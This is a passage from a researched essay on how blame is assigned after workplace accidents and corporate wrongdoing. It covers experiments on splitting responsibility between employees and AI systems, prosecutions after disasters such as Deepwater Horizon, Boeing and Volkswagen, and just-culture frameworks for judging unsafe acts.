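The employee's share of the responsibility rose in every comparison when the partner was an AI system. It made no significant difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or merely mixed up file numbers. In the first experiment, participants still gave the AI system slightly more than half of the responsibility, but less than they would have given a colleague.

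Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is autonomy. Participants in the experiment with file numbers rated the employee as much freer to make decisions than the AI system, and this difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which responsibility shifted. The direction of cause is uncertain, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility and may have been justifying their answer. The researchers also measured whether people thought the AI had a mind and whether working with it threatened their self-worth, but neither explained the shift.

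These studies were not preregistered, and all of the scenarios involved bank loans. A more serious limit for the question of frontline blame is that the slider only let participants divide blame between the employee and the machine. They couldn't blame the manager who had paired the employee with the system, the executive who had bought it or the company that had built it, so any blame they took away from the machine had to go to the employee. If a bank reasoned in the same way, the employee would become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs blame for the failure of an automated system that she barely controlled.

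Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, found that responsibility shifted the other way under some conditions. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, then ran a preregistered experiment in which the same managers reviewed five documents containing deliberate errors. The documents were identical except for a label that attributed them to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Across the whole sample, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome.

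The label did have an effect among the 23 per cent of managers who said their organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts. The "AI employee" label led these managers to assign about 9 percentage points less accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system than the "tool" label did. They also caught 16 per cent fewer errors and asked for further review 44 per cent more often. When an interviewer asked who is at fault when the AI makes a mistake, one manager answered that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". According to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, a participant described colleagues who routinely blamed their errors on an AI system named Kevin.

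These results come from a subgroup of roughly 290 managers, split across three labels, in a preliminary paper. The researchers randomly assigned the labels, but not which companies listed AI agents on their organisational charts. Companies that do so tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, so something other than the charts might explain why the label mattered there.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they compare different things. Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether people hold an AI system less responsible than a human colleague after harm is discovered. Wiles and colleagues tested whether managers checking an AI system's work hold it more responsible when their employer calls it an employee instead of a tool. A company could therefore make its managers feel less accountable by giving the software a job title, while the clerk who works beside it might still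 take most of the blame when an audit finds an error.

### Surveys that offer more people to blame

People spread blame widely when a questionnaire allows it. Researchers at the Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when an AI system makes a "consequential" error. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter chose the employee using it, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Avalara, a tax software company, asked who is responsible when an AI agent fails. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* reports that the most common answer was that it was unclear or that no one was.

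TRADESAFE, an American supplier of safety equipment, surveyed 514 people in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades in September 2026. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) describes a small experiment in the survey. Respondents saw a safety procedure containing a mistake, and read either that a person had written it, that an AI system had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that an AI system had drafted it without review. When the unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 28 per cent blamed company leadership, 28 per cent blamed the safety department, and 9 per cent blamed the employee who had handled the document.

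| Survey | One employee | Managers, leaders or a team | Vendor | Unclear or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton, business leaders | About 25% | About 25% the employee's manager, and a similar share the risk team | About 10% | About 10% |
| TRADESAFE, workers, unreviewed AI draft | 9% | 56% leadership or safety department | Not reported | Not reported |
| Avalara | 20%, the person who manages or deploys the agent | 19% the team, 16% the executive who approved it | 22%, where the contract specifies it | 23% |

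These surveys can't establish that managers blame employees and workers blame managers, because their questions differed as well as their respondents. The Wharton question concerned an employee who was using an AI system and might have used it badly. In TRADESAFE's scenario, the mistake was already in the procedure, so a worker who followed it had broken no rule. Some of TRADESAFE's respondents were also company leaders. A fair comparison would put the same scenario to managers and workers.

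TRADESAFE's result for review is more informative, because respondents were randomly assigned to the versions. Leadership and the safety department together received 49 per cent of the blame when a person had written the faulty procedure and 39 per cent when someone had reviewed the AI draft. If the three groups were of equal size, with about 171 people each, chance could easily produce the 7-point gap between the unreviewed draft and the human-written procedure, but is unlikely to have produced the 17-point gap between the unreviewed and reviewed drafts. Review appears to protect leaders from blame. Tilo does not give the share who blamed the reviewer, so it is unclear whether the blame moved down to whoever signed the document.

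The same survey suggests why leaders and workers might disagree about an accident. Among company leaders, 74 per cent said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents, compared with 36 per cent of frontline workers and 23 per cent of safety professionals. Safety culture surveys show a similar gap. After an accident, a leader who believes that a check took place will ask who missed the error, while a worker who has never seen a check will ask why there wasn't one. TRADESAFE's figures need independent confirmation because the company sells safety products and its vice-president used the findings to argue for review by qualified people.

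### Nobody has varied the words "safety culture"

In the experiments and surveys, people's answers depended on what they knew about the circumstances and whom they could blame. Readers who learned about the fitters' constraints proposed fewer remedies aimed at the fitters. When business leaders had a longer list of candidates for blame, about three-quarters of their answers named someone other than the employee. An accident report that describes only the last few minutes, or a form with a single box for the person at fault, could therefore push blame towards frontline workers without mentioning culture.

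None of these researchers varied whether a report used the phrase "safety culture". In the study by Heraghty and colleagues, one reader of the multiple accounts did use the word "culture", proposing to "Change the culture associated with safety paperwork". This reader was objecting to the use of risk assessment forms to apportion blame, and so used the word to criticise management practice and defend the fitters.

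A simple experiment could test directly whether the phrase "poor safety culture" changes whom readers blame. A researcher could write a report on the bakery accident that included the missing guard, the refused request and the short staffing. Some readers would get that report, and others would get the same report with an added sentence naming a poor safety culture as the root cause. Readers would then divide the blame among the injured woman, her shift, the supervisor, the plant manager and head office. Since every reader would have the same facts, any difference between the groups would come from the added sentence. A third version could locate the poor culture in the boardroom, to show whether the phrase itself or the people it was applied to affected the blame.

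If 28 per cent of readers blamed the injured woman most without the sentence and 38 per cent did so with it, the researcher would need about 340 readers for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, compared with 31 in Heraghty and colleagues' accident-report study.

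## Who is prosecuted and who is dismissed after corporate disasters

Participants in an experiment can blame anyone on a questionnaire without consequence, but prosecutors have to prove a case against each person they charge. Employers can usually dismiss someone on much weaker evidence. A few famous trials are a poor guide to who is usually prosecuted or dismissed, so legal scholars have tried to count the cases.

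### Counting the people charged

Garrett's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) examined 306 agreements that US prosecutors made with companies between 2001 and 2014. Under such an agreement a company admits wrongdoing and usually pays a penalty, and prosecutors postpone the criminal case or don't bring one. Prosecutors charged no officer or employee at 202 of the companies, about two-thirds, and charged 414 people at the other 104.

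Of those 414 defendants, 266 pleaded guilty and 42 were convicted at trial. Only 128 of these 308 went to jail, for an average of 40 months. Prosecutors lost about 15 per cent of the cases through dismissals and acquittals, which Garrett calls far more than is typical in federal white-collar cases.

About three in ten of the defendants were presidents (13), chief executives (26), chief financial officers (28) or vice-presidents (59). Most of the rest were middle managers. These figures are not evidence that prosecutors mainly pursue people at the bottom of a company. But Garrett counted corporate crime in general, including foreign bribery, which frontline workers have few chances to commit. The people nearest an explosion hold much lower ranks.

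A company that wants lenient treatment investigates itself and gives prosecutors the results. Garrett (2016), in *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions*, worried that the executives who control the negotiations may let lower-level employees take the blame. In September 2015 the Justice Department announced that companies would get credit for cooperating only if they identified everyone involved in the misconduct, whatever their seniority. Sally Yates, who wrote the policy, said she did not want companies to offer up "the vice president in charge of going to jail". Garrett doubted that prosecutors could tell whether a company had named everyone, since they depended on its own investigation.

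A newer working paper by Dain Donelson, Justin Hopkins and Andrea Tillet compares executives with others accused of white-collar crime. According to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, it covers more than 7,000 allegations, including cases that federal prosecutors declined to bring, which studies of court records miss. Executives were 23 per cent less likely to be prosecuted than other people accused of similar crimes. Once charged, they were 12 per cent more likely to face a jail sentence, and their sentences were nearly eight months longer. The researchers conclude that the two effects roughly cancel out, so executives as a group can expect about the same penalty as others.

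They attribute the pattern to prosecutors' caution. Cases against executives lasted 341 days longer and were twice as likely to go to trial, so prosecutors brought only the strongest ones. This counts against the idea that executives are immune once an agency has accused them, but it doesn't cover executives who were never accused because the evidence implicated only their subordinates.

Recent official totals give little information about the rank of the people charged. The Justice Department reported that its Fraud Section charged 234 individuals in 2024, and JD Supra's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section’s 2025 Year in Review* gives 265 for 2025. Settlements and similar outcomes with companies fell from 104 in 2024 to 74 in 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update*, a law firm's tally.

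Price-fixing is an exception to the rule that companies settle and individuals go free. The Justice Department's *Corporations & Individuals Charged* (2025) shows that its antitrust lawyers charged 275 individuals and 91 companies from 2016 to 2025, with more individuals than companies charged every year. Price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors, so somebody has to attend a meeting or send a message, and accidents seldom leave that kind of evidence.

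### Why proof gets harder higher up

For most serious crimes, prosecutors must prove not only that the defendant committed the act but also that he intended the harm, knew the relevant facts, or disregarded a risk he was aware of. Buell, a law professor at Duke, argues in *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* (2024) that this pushes prosecutors towards the working level, where the act and the state of mind are easiest to prove.

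Suppose the woman at the invented bakery had died. Witnesses could testify that her supervisor walked past the turning rollers every night. If the maintenance supervisor had asked for the missing guard in writing, prosecutors could show that the plant manager knew about it. Head office had approved the year's total spending and never heard of the rollers. Its decision may have mattered as much as the plant manager's, but nobody there had the knowledge that might have made it a crime.

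Ordinary delegation can keep executives ignorant without their planning it. In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position, cutting power to the steering and preventing the airbags from opening. More than 120 people had died. Buell reports that investigators found almost nobody who knew both that the switch was defective and that it was causing accidents. Staff used the term "the GM nod" for meetings at which everyone agreed that something should be done and nobody then did it. One engineer had corrected the switch without filing the required paperwork, which made the defect harder to trace. Prosecutors charged neither him nor anyone else at the company, which settled for $900 million. But Texas prosecutors had charged a driver with manslaughter over a passenger's death in one of the cars, and only later dropped the case.

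English law has applied a similar test to companies. Under the identification doctrine, a company is guilty of a crime that requires a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" had that state of mind. In the best-known case, in 1971, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, cleared the supermarket chain Tesco of advertising washing powder at a lower price than it charged. Tesco argued that it had a proper system of supervision and that the fault lay with "another person", the manager of the shop. The judges agreed that a shop manager was too junior to count as Tesco. A large company could thus escape conviction by showing that a subordinate had failed.

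The doctrine also protected the owners of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The assistant bosun, who should have closed the doors, was asleep in his cabin. Captains had earlier asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers had refused. The public inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" from the directors down. Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter, but the trial collapsed in 1990 because they could not show that any one senior person had been grossly negligent.

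American federal law is stricter with companies. A company is liable for a crime that any employee commits in the course of the job, even if it had a programme to prevent such crimes. An American company can therefore plead guilty even when prosecutors cannot prove that any executive committed a crime, which helps explain why Garrett found so many settlements without individual defendants. The Justice Department's present leaders want fewer such settlements. Mondaq's *DOJ Leaders Affirm New Approach to Corporate Criminal Enforcement* reports that Todd Blanche, then the department's second-ranking official, told prosecutors to seek corporate settlements only when they can identify a culpable individual. Prosecutors who followed that rule strictly might have had no case against General Motors.

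### The rig supervisors and the test pilot

BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster came five years after its explosion at Texas City. The drilling rig blew up in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and agreed to pay $4 billion. According to Buell, prosecutors traced the explosion to rig staff failing to alert managers onshore in time for them to intervene.

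After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, prosecutors charged Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, the most senior BP employees at the well, under an old maritime law that requires only proof of negligence. A judge dismissed those charges, and an appeals court agreed that the law covered people who navigate a vessel, not people who drill from one. A jury later acquitted Kaluza of polluting the water, while Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour. David Rainey, BP's head of exploration in the Gulf, was acquitted of misleading the government about the size of the spill. Kurt Mix, an engineer who had helped to cap the well, was charged with obstruction for deleting text messages, but prosecutors dropped the charge when he pleaded guilty to a computer misdemeanour.

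BP was convicted over 11 deaths, but no individual was. Buell thinks prosecutors could hardly have charged more senior people, because events moved too fast for corporate managers to take part, and choosing a riskier drilling strategy is not a crime.

Boeing's case is similar. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of faulty sensor data. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the decisions that led to this. Boeing modified an old design instead of developing a new one, partly to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. During development it gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor. Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies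 aircraft, overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns.

None of those decisions fitted a federal crime. Prosecutors instead accused Boeing of deceiving the FAA about MCAS so that the agency would not require expensive pilot retraining. In January 2021 Boeing settled for $2.5 billion in an agreement stating that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. That October a grand jury indicted Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, who had dealt with the FAA. He had once written to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

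Prosecutors have charged no one else. In 2024 they found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, but in November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against the company at the prosecutors' request, after a new settlement worth $1.1 billion. Buell grants that the scapegoat argument may have some merit, but adds that to convict an executive, prosecutors would have had to prove that he both understood the engineering problem and took part in the talks with the FAA.

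### Volkswagen and Wells Fargo

Volkswagen sold diesel cars from 2009 to 2015 with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. In October 2015 Michael Horn, who ran its American business, told a congressional committee that this was not a corporate decision and blamed a couple of software engineers. According to Buell, people at the highest levels approved the scheme. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion.

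American prosecutors charged eight people but arrested and convicted only two, an engineer and a manager who had dealt with regulators. Both went to prison. The other six, including the former Volkswagen chief executive Martin Winterkorn, are in Germany, and the Americans cannot arrest them unless they are extradited.

German courts have convicted more senior people at Volkswagen, though slowly. Rupert Stadler, the former head of its subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence of 21 months and had to pay €1.1 million, according to *VW-Abgasaffäre ohne Ende*, a summary of the trials by the news agency dpa-AFX. That verdict is final. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud, sentencing two to prison and giving the other two suspended sentences. All four remain free while they appeal. They call themselves pawns. According to Infostart's *Volkswagen-dízelbotrány*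 (2025), they argued that they had told their superiors everything or had not known that the software was illegal.

Winterkorn was due to stand trial with them. He denies criminal responsibility, and the court has halted his case because of his health. After the 2025 verdict, 31 other people still faced trial in Braunschweig, according to AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. The last of the large trials opened more than 11 years after the scandal broke. Its six defendants held senior posts at Volkswagen, and the court has scheduled hearings until December 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*. The engineer who pleaded guilty first had served his sentence years before most of the managers went on trial.

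At the American bank Wells Fargo, the bank's own decisions did more than prosecutors' to determine who was punished. Branch staff had opened accounts without customers' knowledge to meet sales targets. Kenh14's *Sa thải 5.300 nhân viên ngân hàng Big 4*, a Vietnamese news report, lists more than 1.5 million deposit accounts and over 560,000 credit card applications, figures that emerged in 2016 along with a $185 million fine. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over several years. John Stumpf, its chief executive, blamed the misconduct on staff who had failed to live up to a good culture. He denied that the bank gave staff any incentive to do bad things, and said he didn't want people who would not honour its "vision and values".

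Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, had meanwhile announced her retirement. In April 2017, after its own investigation faulted the sales culture and the people who ran it, the bank's board reclassified her departure as a dismissal and took back tens of millions of dollars from her and Stumpf. In 2020 Stumpf accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

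The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, had begun proceedings in 2020 against 11 people, as Reg Report's *3 former Wells execs fined a combined $18.5M in penalties* (2025) notes. The last three cases ended far more leniently than they began:

| Former executive | Penalty ordered in January 2025 | Penalty after settlement in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claudia Russ Anderson, risk officer for the branch division | $10 million and an industry ban | None, and a consent order in place of the ban |
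| David Julian, chief auditor | $7 million | $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko, executive audit director | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

The original penalties come from the OCC (2025), which announced the auditors' settlements that April. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports the end of Russ Anderson's case. The auditors settled without admitting the allegations, and McLinko's lawyer told Inman that his client had done nothing wrong (*$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive*, 2025). Regulators may have misjudged these three people or tired of the litigation. Other executives have lost pay. Wells Fargo defeated a lawsuit by Timothy Sloan, Stumpf's successor, over about $34 million in pay that he said it had withheld, according to Law360's *Wells Fargo Beats Ex-CEO's $34M Back-Pay Lawsuit*.

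### The chief executive of Massey Energy

On 5 April 2010, two weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, a blast killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Prosecutors worked their way up the company, first convicting the mine's head of security for lying to investigators and trying to destroy records, and then the mine superintendent, who admitted that staff had warned miners underground when inspectors arrived. They then convicted David Hughart, who ran another group of mines for the same owner, Massey Energy. He told the court that the warnings were company policy and that the chief executive had ordered them.

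Don Blankenship headed Massey Energy when its Upper Big Branch mine exploded in 2010. Unlike most heads of large companies, he left a detailed record of his involvement. He received production figures from the mine every half hour and daily reports of its safety violations, and he recorded many of his own telephone calls. In December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety laws but acquitted him of lying to investors and regulators about the company's safety record.

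Conspiring to break the safety laws was only a misdemeanour, so the judge gave Blankenship the maximum of one year in prison. His subordinates had received longer terms, because they had committed felonies such as lying to investigators and obstructing inspectors:

| Defendant | Post | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Hughie Stover | Head of security at the mine | 36 months |
| Gary May | Superintendent of the mine | 21 months |
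| David Hughart | President of another group of Massey mines | 42 months |
| Don Blankenship | Chief executive | 12 months |

Blankenship has always maintained his innocence. He blamed the explosion on a surge of natural gas and said that regulators had forced the mine to weaken its ventilation. In 2019 a magistrate judge recommended overturning the conviction because prosecutors had withheld documents from the defence, but the trial judge refused, and an appeals court upheld her decision in 2021. Massey's new owner, Alpha Natural Resources, had avoided prosecution in 2011 by agreeing to pay about $210 million.

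### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if the automated system failed, sat behind the wheel. Police found that a television programme had been streaming on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages.

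The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The car never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one several months earlier. The company could review recordings of its drivers but rarely did. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors and attributed this to an "inadequate safety culture".

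Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the March 2018 crash in which one of its self-driving test cars killed her. It closed its Arizona testing programme that May, with the loss of about 300 jobs. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and published no detailed reasons. The following year a grand jury indicted Rafaela Vasquez, the car's safety driver, for negligent homicide. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

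The researcher Madeleine Elish had described this pattern two years before the crash. Her term, the moral crumple zone, compares the blamed operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator protects the automated system and those who built it. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009. Engineers had automated much of the control in both, but the public and investigators still looked first at the people at the controls. Elish's explanation is that control has spread across people and machines while ideas of responsibility still centre on one person, and the operator is the easiest person to see.

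Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone. Elish had in mind operators with little control over what happened, and the safety board thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to hit her less hard. Watching the road was Vasquez's entire job. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, staying alert for hours beside a machine that almost never needs them, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down. A prosecutor who charges only the driver does not have to ask a jury to consider Uber's decisions. The Texas driver whose car had a faulty ignition switch is a clearer example, since she could not have known about the defect.

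### Laws that reach higher

Some laws make it harder for executives to use delegation as a defence. Under the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors can convict an executive of certain offences without proving that he knew of them, if he had the authority to prevent them and failed to. The Supreme Court confirmed the rule in 1975 when it upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the Acme supermarket chain. Food inspectors had told Park about rats in an Acme warehouse, and he said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. Tesco had avoided conviction four years earlier by blaming a shop manager.

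Park's fine was $250, and the penalties have generally stayed light. In 2007 three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty under the doctrine to the company's misleading marketing of the drug. They paid $34.5 million between them and did not go to jail. Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg business that caused a national salmonella outbreak in 2010, were each sentenced to three months in jail. The doctrine mainly covers food, drugs and pollution, so it would not have applied at Boeing or General Motors.

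Britain replaced the identification doctrine for deaths at work with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Prosecutors must now show that the way senior managers organised the work was a substantial part of a gross failure that caused a death, and they no longer need to find one guilty director. The first conviction came in 2011, when a court fined Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings £385,000 after a trench collapse killed Alexander Wright, a young geologist. The firm had only a handful of employees, and most of the few dozen organisations convicted since have also been small or medium-sized. Prosecutors could usually have convicted a small firm under the old law too, because its director often plans the work himself. The act bars prosecutors from charging individuals with helping to commit the offence.

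Buell considers the broader change of making it a serious crime for a manager to be reckless or negligent about dangerous work. Guilt would be much easier to prove, but he warns that courts could then imprison people for a lower degree of fault than the law has traditionally required. The change might also discourage managers from taking acceptable risks. He puts more hope in regulation that prevents the harm.

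### Scapegoating and difficulty of proof

When only junior people are punished for a disaster, observers often confuse two possible explanations. One is scapegoating, in which people with power direct the blame at a subordinate to protect themselves or the organisation. The other is that prosecutors would charge more senior people if they could, but lack the evidence. Both can lead to the same people being charged, so the list of defendants alone is not enough to tell which occurred.

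Difficulty of proof explains Deepwater Horizon better than scapegoating does. Prosecutors looked for evidence against managers and could not secure a serious conviction even of the two men in charge on the rig. General Motors fits this explanation best, since a company able to offer a scapegoat would have done so, and prosecutors charged no individuals. Upper Big Branch also supports it, because prosecutors did pursue a chief executive who had involved himself closely enough to leave evidence.

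The Boeing case is mixed. No charge obviously fit the design decisions, but the company had accepted an agreement that cleared its senior managers and held its technical pilots responsible for the deception. At Volkswagen, Horn tried to blame engineers in his statement to Congress, whether or not he believed what he said. The courts later rejected his account and convicted managers. Winterkorn has not faced a verdict because of his health.

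Jurors sometimes suspect that a junior defendant is being scapegoated. Buell documents 58 prosecutions after three banking scandals in the United States and Britain, only 19 of which produced convictions that survived appeal. He thinks jurors often accepted the argument that a junior defendant was "just doing their job" and that the company was really at fault. If so, sympathy for subordinates can protect their superiors, because prosecutors need convicted subordinates to testify against the people above them, as Hughart did against Blankenship.

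A company does not need to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt to dismiss an executive or withhold a bonus, so difficulty of proof cannot explain who gets dismissed. Wells Fargo dismissed 5,300 people, most of them junior, while the executives who set the sales targets kept their posts until the scandal became public. BP disciplined the Texas City operators long before it decided what to do about their managers. Many of the dismissed Wells Fargo staff had deceived customers, and some deserved to lose their jobs. But the bank had known for years that it was dismissing people for the same misconduct in many branches, which suggested that the sales targets were causing it.

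The Chernobyl trial shows that a court may pass over operators and still spare the designers, though two of the operators likeliest to be charged had died. In the cases above, talk of culture had no single effect on who was punished. Stumpf appealed to good values to condemn his staff, whereas his board blamed the sales culture when it took back his pay. At General Motors, a culture in which nobody took responsibility helped everyone avoid being charged. The NTSB criticised Uber's safety culture eight months after the prosecutor had cleared the company, and nobody reopened that decision.

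## Just culture and blameless review: attempts to limit blame, and their results

Some employers have tried to limit their own power to discipline and dismiss people after an accident by adopting a just culture, a policy that protects people who report honest mistakes and reserves punishment for reckless or deliberate acts. James Reason, who devised the Swiss cheese model, set out a procedure for it in a 1997 book. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who runs a risk-management firm, wrote a paper on it for health-care executives in 2001. PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007) credits that paper with making just culture a focus for people trying to reconcile "no blame" with accountability.

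In his foreword to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), Reason argued that the "no-blame" policies of the 1990s improved on punishment but ignored people who wilfully and repeatedly took dangerous risks. GAIN was a network of airlines, regulators, unions and manufacturers. He wrote that, in the experience of aviation organisations, only around 10 per cent of the actions that contribute to bad events are culpable. Workers who believe this can report the rest without fear, and managers learn about hazards that they would otherwise miss. Reason gave no count to support the figure, which depends on which actions each organisation considered culpable.

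### Reason's decision tree

Reason's procedure deals with one unsafe act at a time. Whoever is judging the act works through these questions:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it may be sabotage, which is a matter for the police.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or drugs? Reason is more lenient if there was a medical reason.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, this is a possible reckless violation. If it wasn't, the system induced the violation.
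4. If the person did not knowingly break a rule, would an equally competent and well-motivated colleague have made the same error? This is the substitution test. Someone who fails it, and whose training and experience were adequate, may have been negligent.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? Someone who does may need training or counselling, but is not necessarily culpable.

Marx sorts conduct into human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional violation, and gives most weight to whether the person was aware of the risk. In his scheme, an employee who should have noticed a danger but didn't is negligent and goes unpunished, while one who saw the danger and took the risk without good reason is reckless. American hospitals have turned such distinctions into flow charts. UMMS (2020), a hospital group in Maryland, uses one to instruct its managers to console staff who make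 an error, coach those whose behaviour was risky, and consider corrective action against the reckless. A reminder to check for system failure as well appears beside each result.

### The bakery injury, judged by different people

The woman at the invented bakery meant to reach into the rollers but not to crush her hand. She was sober and knew the written rule about switching off the machine, so in Reason's decision tree her case depends on whether the rule was workable.

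| Who answers | Was the rule workable? | Result in Reason's tree |
|---|---|---|
| The plant manager | Yes, because switching off and restarting takes six minutes | Possible reckless violation |
| A colleague on the night shift | No, because nobody working alone could follow it and finish the orders | System-induced violation |
| The maintenance supervisor | No, because managers were using the rule as a substitute for the guard he had asked for | System-induced violation |

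None of them has to lie or dispute a fact. The colleague and the plant manager disagree about how much lost production makes a rule unworkable, and the tree does not set a threshold.

The order of the questions used to judge blame also matters. A worker who clears jams with the rollers turning would easily pass the substitution test, because everyone else on the night shift does the same. But Reason applies that test only to people who did not knowingly break a rule, which excludes her. In NHS England's *Being fair tool*, used after patients are harmed, the substitution test comes first. If a worker's peers would have done the same, managers return to investigating the system, unless they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. The earlier NHS Improvement guide began with whether the harm was deliberate, so managers had to consider the rarest explanation first.

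The substitution test can excuse too much, because it clears anyone whose colleagues share the same bad habit. Reason later added a foresight test, which checks whether the person did something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely. Wedging a guard open for a bet would count. But another of his examples is becoming exhausted by working a double shift, and workers rarely set their own shifts. GAIN adds that there may be other reasons for such behaviour, so the substitution test should still be applied afterwards.

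Reason wanted the tree applied separately to every unsafe act that led to an accident, so it could also be applied to the plant manager's refusal to buy the guard, though it would probably clear him. He meant to refuse but not to hurt anyone. Unless he knew that a law or company standard required the guard, he broke no procedure, and another manager with the same budget might also have bought the oven. Workers have written rules for many of their movements, whereas managers have discretion, so workers will fail a test built around broken rules more often, even if everyone applies it honestly.

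The psychologist Patrick Hudson tried to correct this in a 2004 version for the oil company Shell, which GAIN reproduces. His chart sets out duties for workers, supervisors and managers for each type of violation. When people can't get the job done by following a procedure, managers have to explain how poor procedures were signed off. When everyone breaks a rule routinely, the chart calls for coaching people at all levels for having condoned it. At the bakery, the plant manager would have to account for the six-minute restart, whatever happened to the woman.

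### Who draws the line

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *Just culture* (2008) that a better decision tree would not solve the problem. In his view, people construct culpability afterwards, when they choose how to describe what happened, rather than finding it in the act itself. He argues that each of the tree's questions requires another judgment. Someone has to decide what a person intended, and on what evidence. Calling an adaptation a "violation" already assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong. A gap in training by one standard may be normal practice by another.

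His main example is a British surgeon in New Zealand who was charged with manslaughter after three patients died during or soon after his operations. The deaths could also be blamed on a failure to check the surgeon's skills, or on the hospital giving him medical students instead of regular junior staff. Prosecutors pursuing manslaughter can only punish the surgeon, whereas the hospital could respond to the other explanations by changing how it checks and supports surgeons.

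Dekker therefore thinks the important question is who has the power to decide. He warns that a regulator that had neglected its oversight would have an interest in seeing an individual prosecuted. The same reasoning applies to an employer. The earlier NHS guide, NHS England's *A just culture guide*, says it supports "a conversation between managers", and managers may have written the roster or refused the equipment in question. Dekker also told PSNet, an American patient-safety site, that people in the United States tend to treat just culture as a way to hold employees accountable.

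Dekker's philosophical claim is weaker than his practical advice. Judgments about recklessness depend on the person making them, but some are better supported than others, and Dekker grants that they can be made. At Chernobyl, anyone with the documents could establish that the rule against running below 700 megawatts had not existed. Dekker advises organisations to settle in advance who decides, include practitioners from the same trade, and keep the direct supervisor from being the first to deal with the person involved. This advice is useful even to someone who thinks recklessness is a plain fact. The current NHS tool meets part of it, since managers may use the tool only if someone from patient safety and someone from the workforce team work through it together, but both people still work for the organisation whose decisions may be at issue.

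### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation regulators have gone further by promising to protect people who report incidents. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and others have been able to report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA can't punish anyone, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents, so a pilot who would avoid a penalty after a near miss may still be penalised if the same mistake causes a crash.

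A 2003 European directive barred states from taking legal proceedings against people who report incidents, except for gross negligence. Dekker objects that the state's own courts decide what counts as gross negligence, so a controller can't know before reporting whether the protection will apply.

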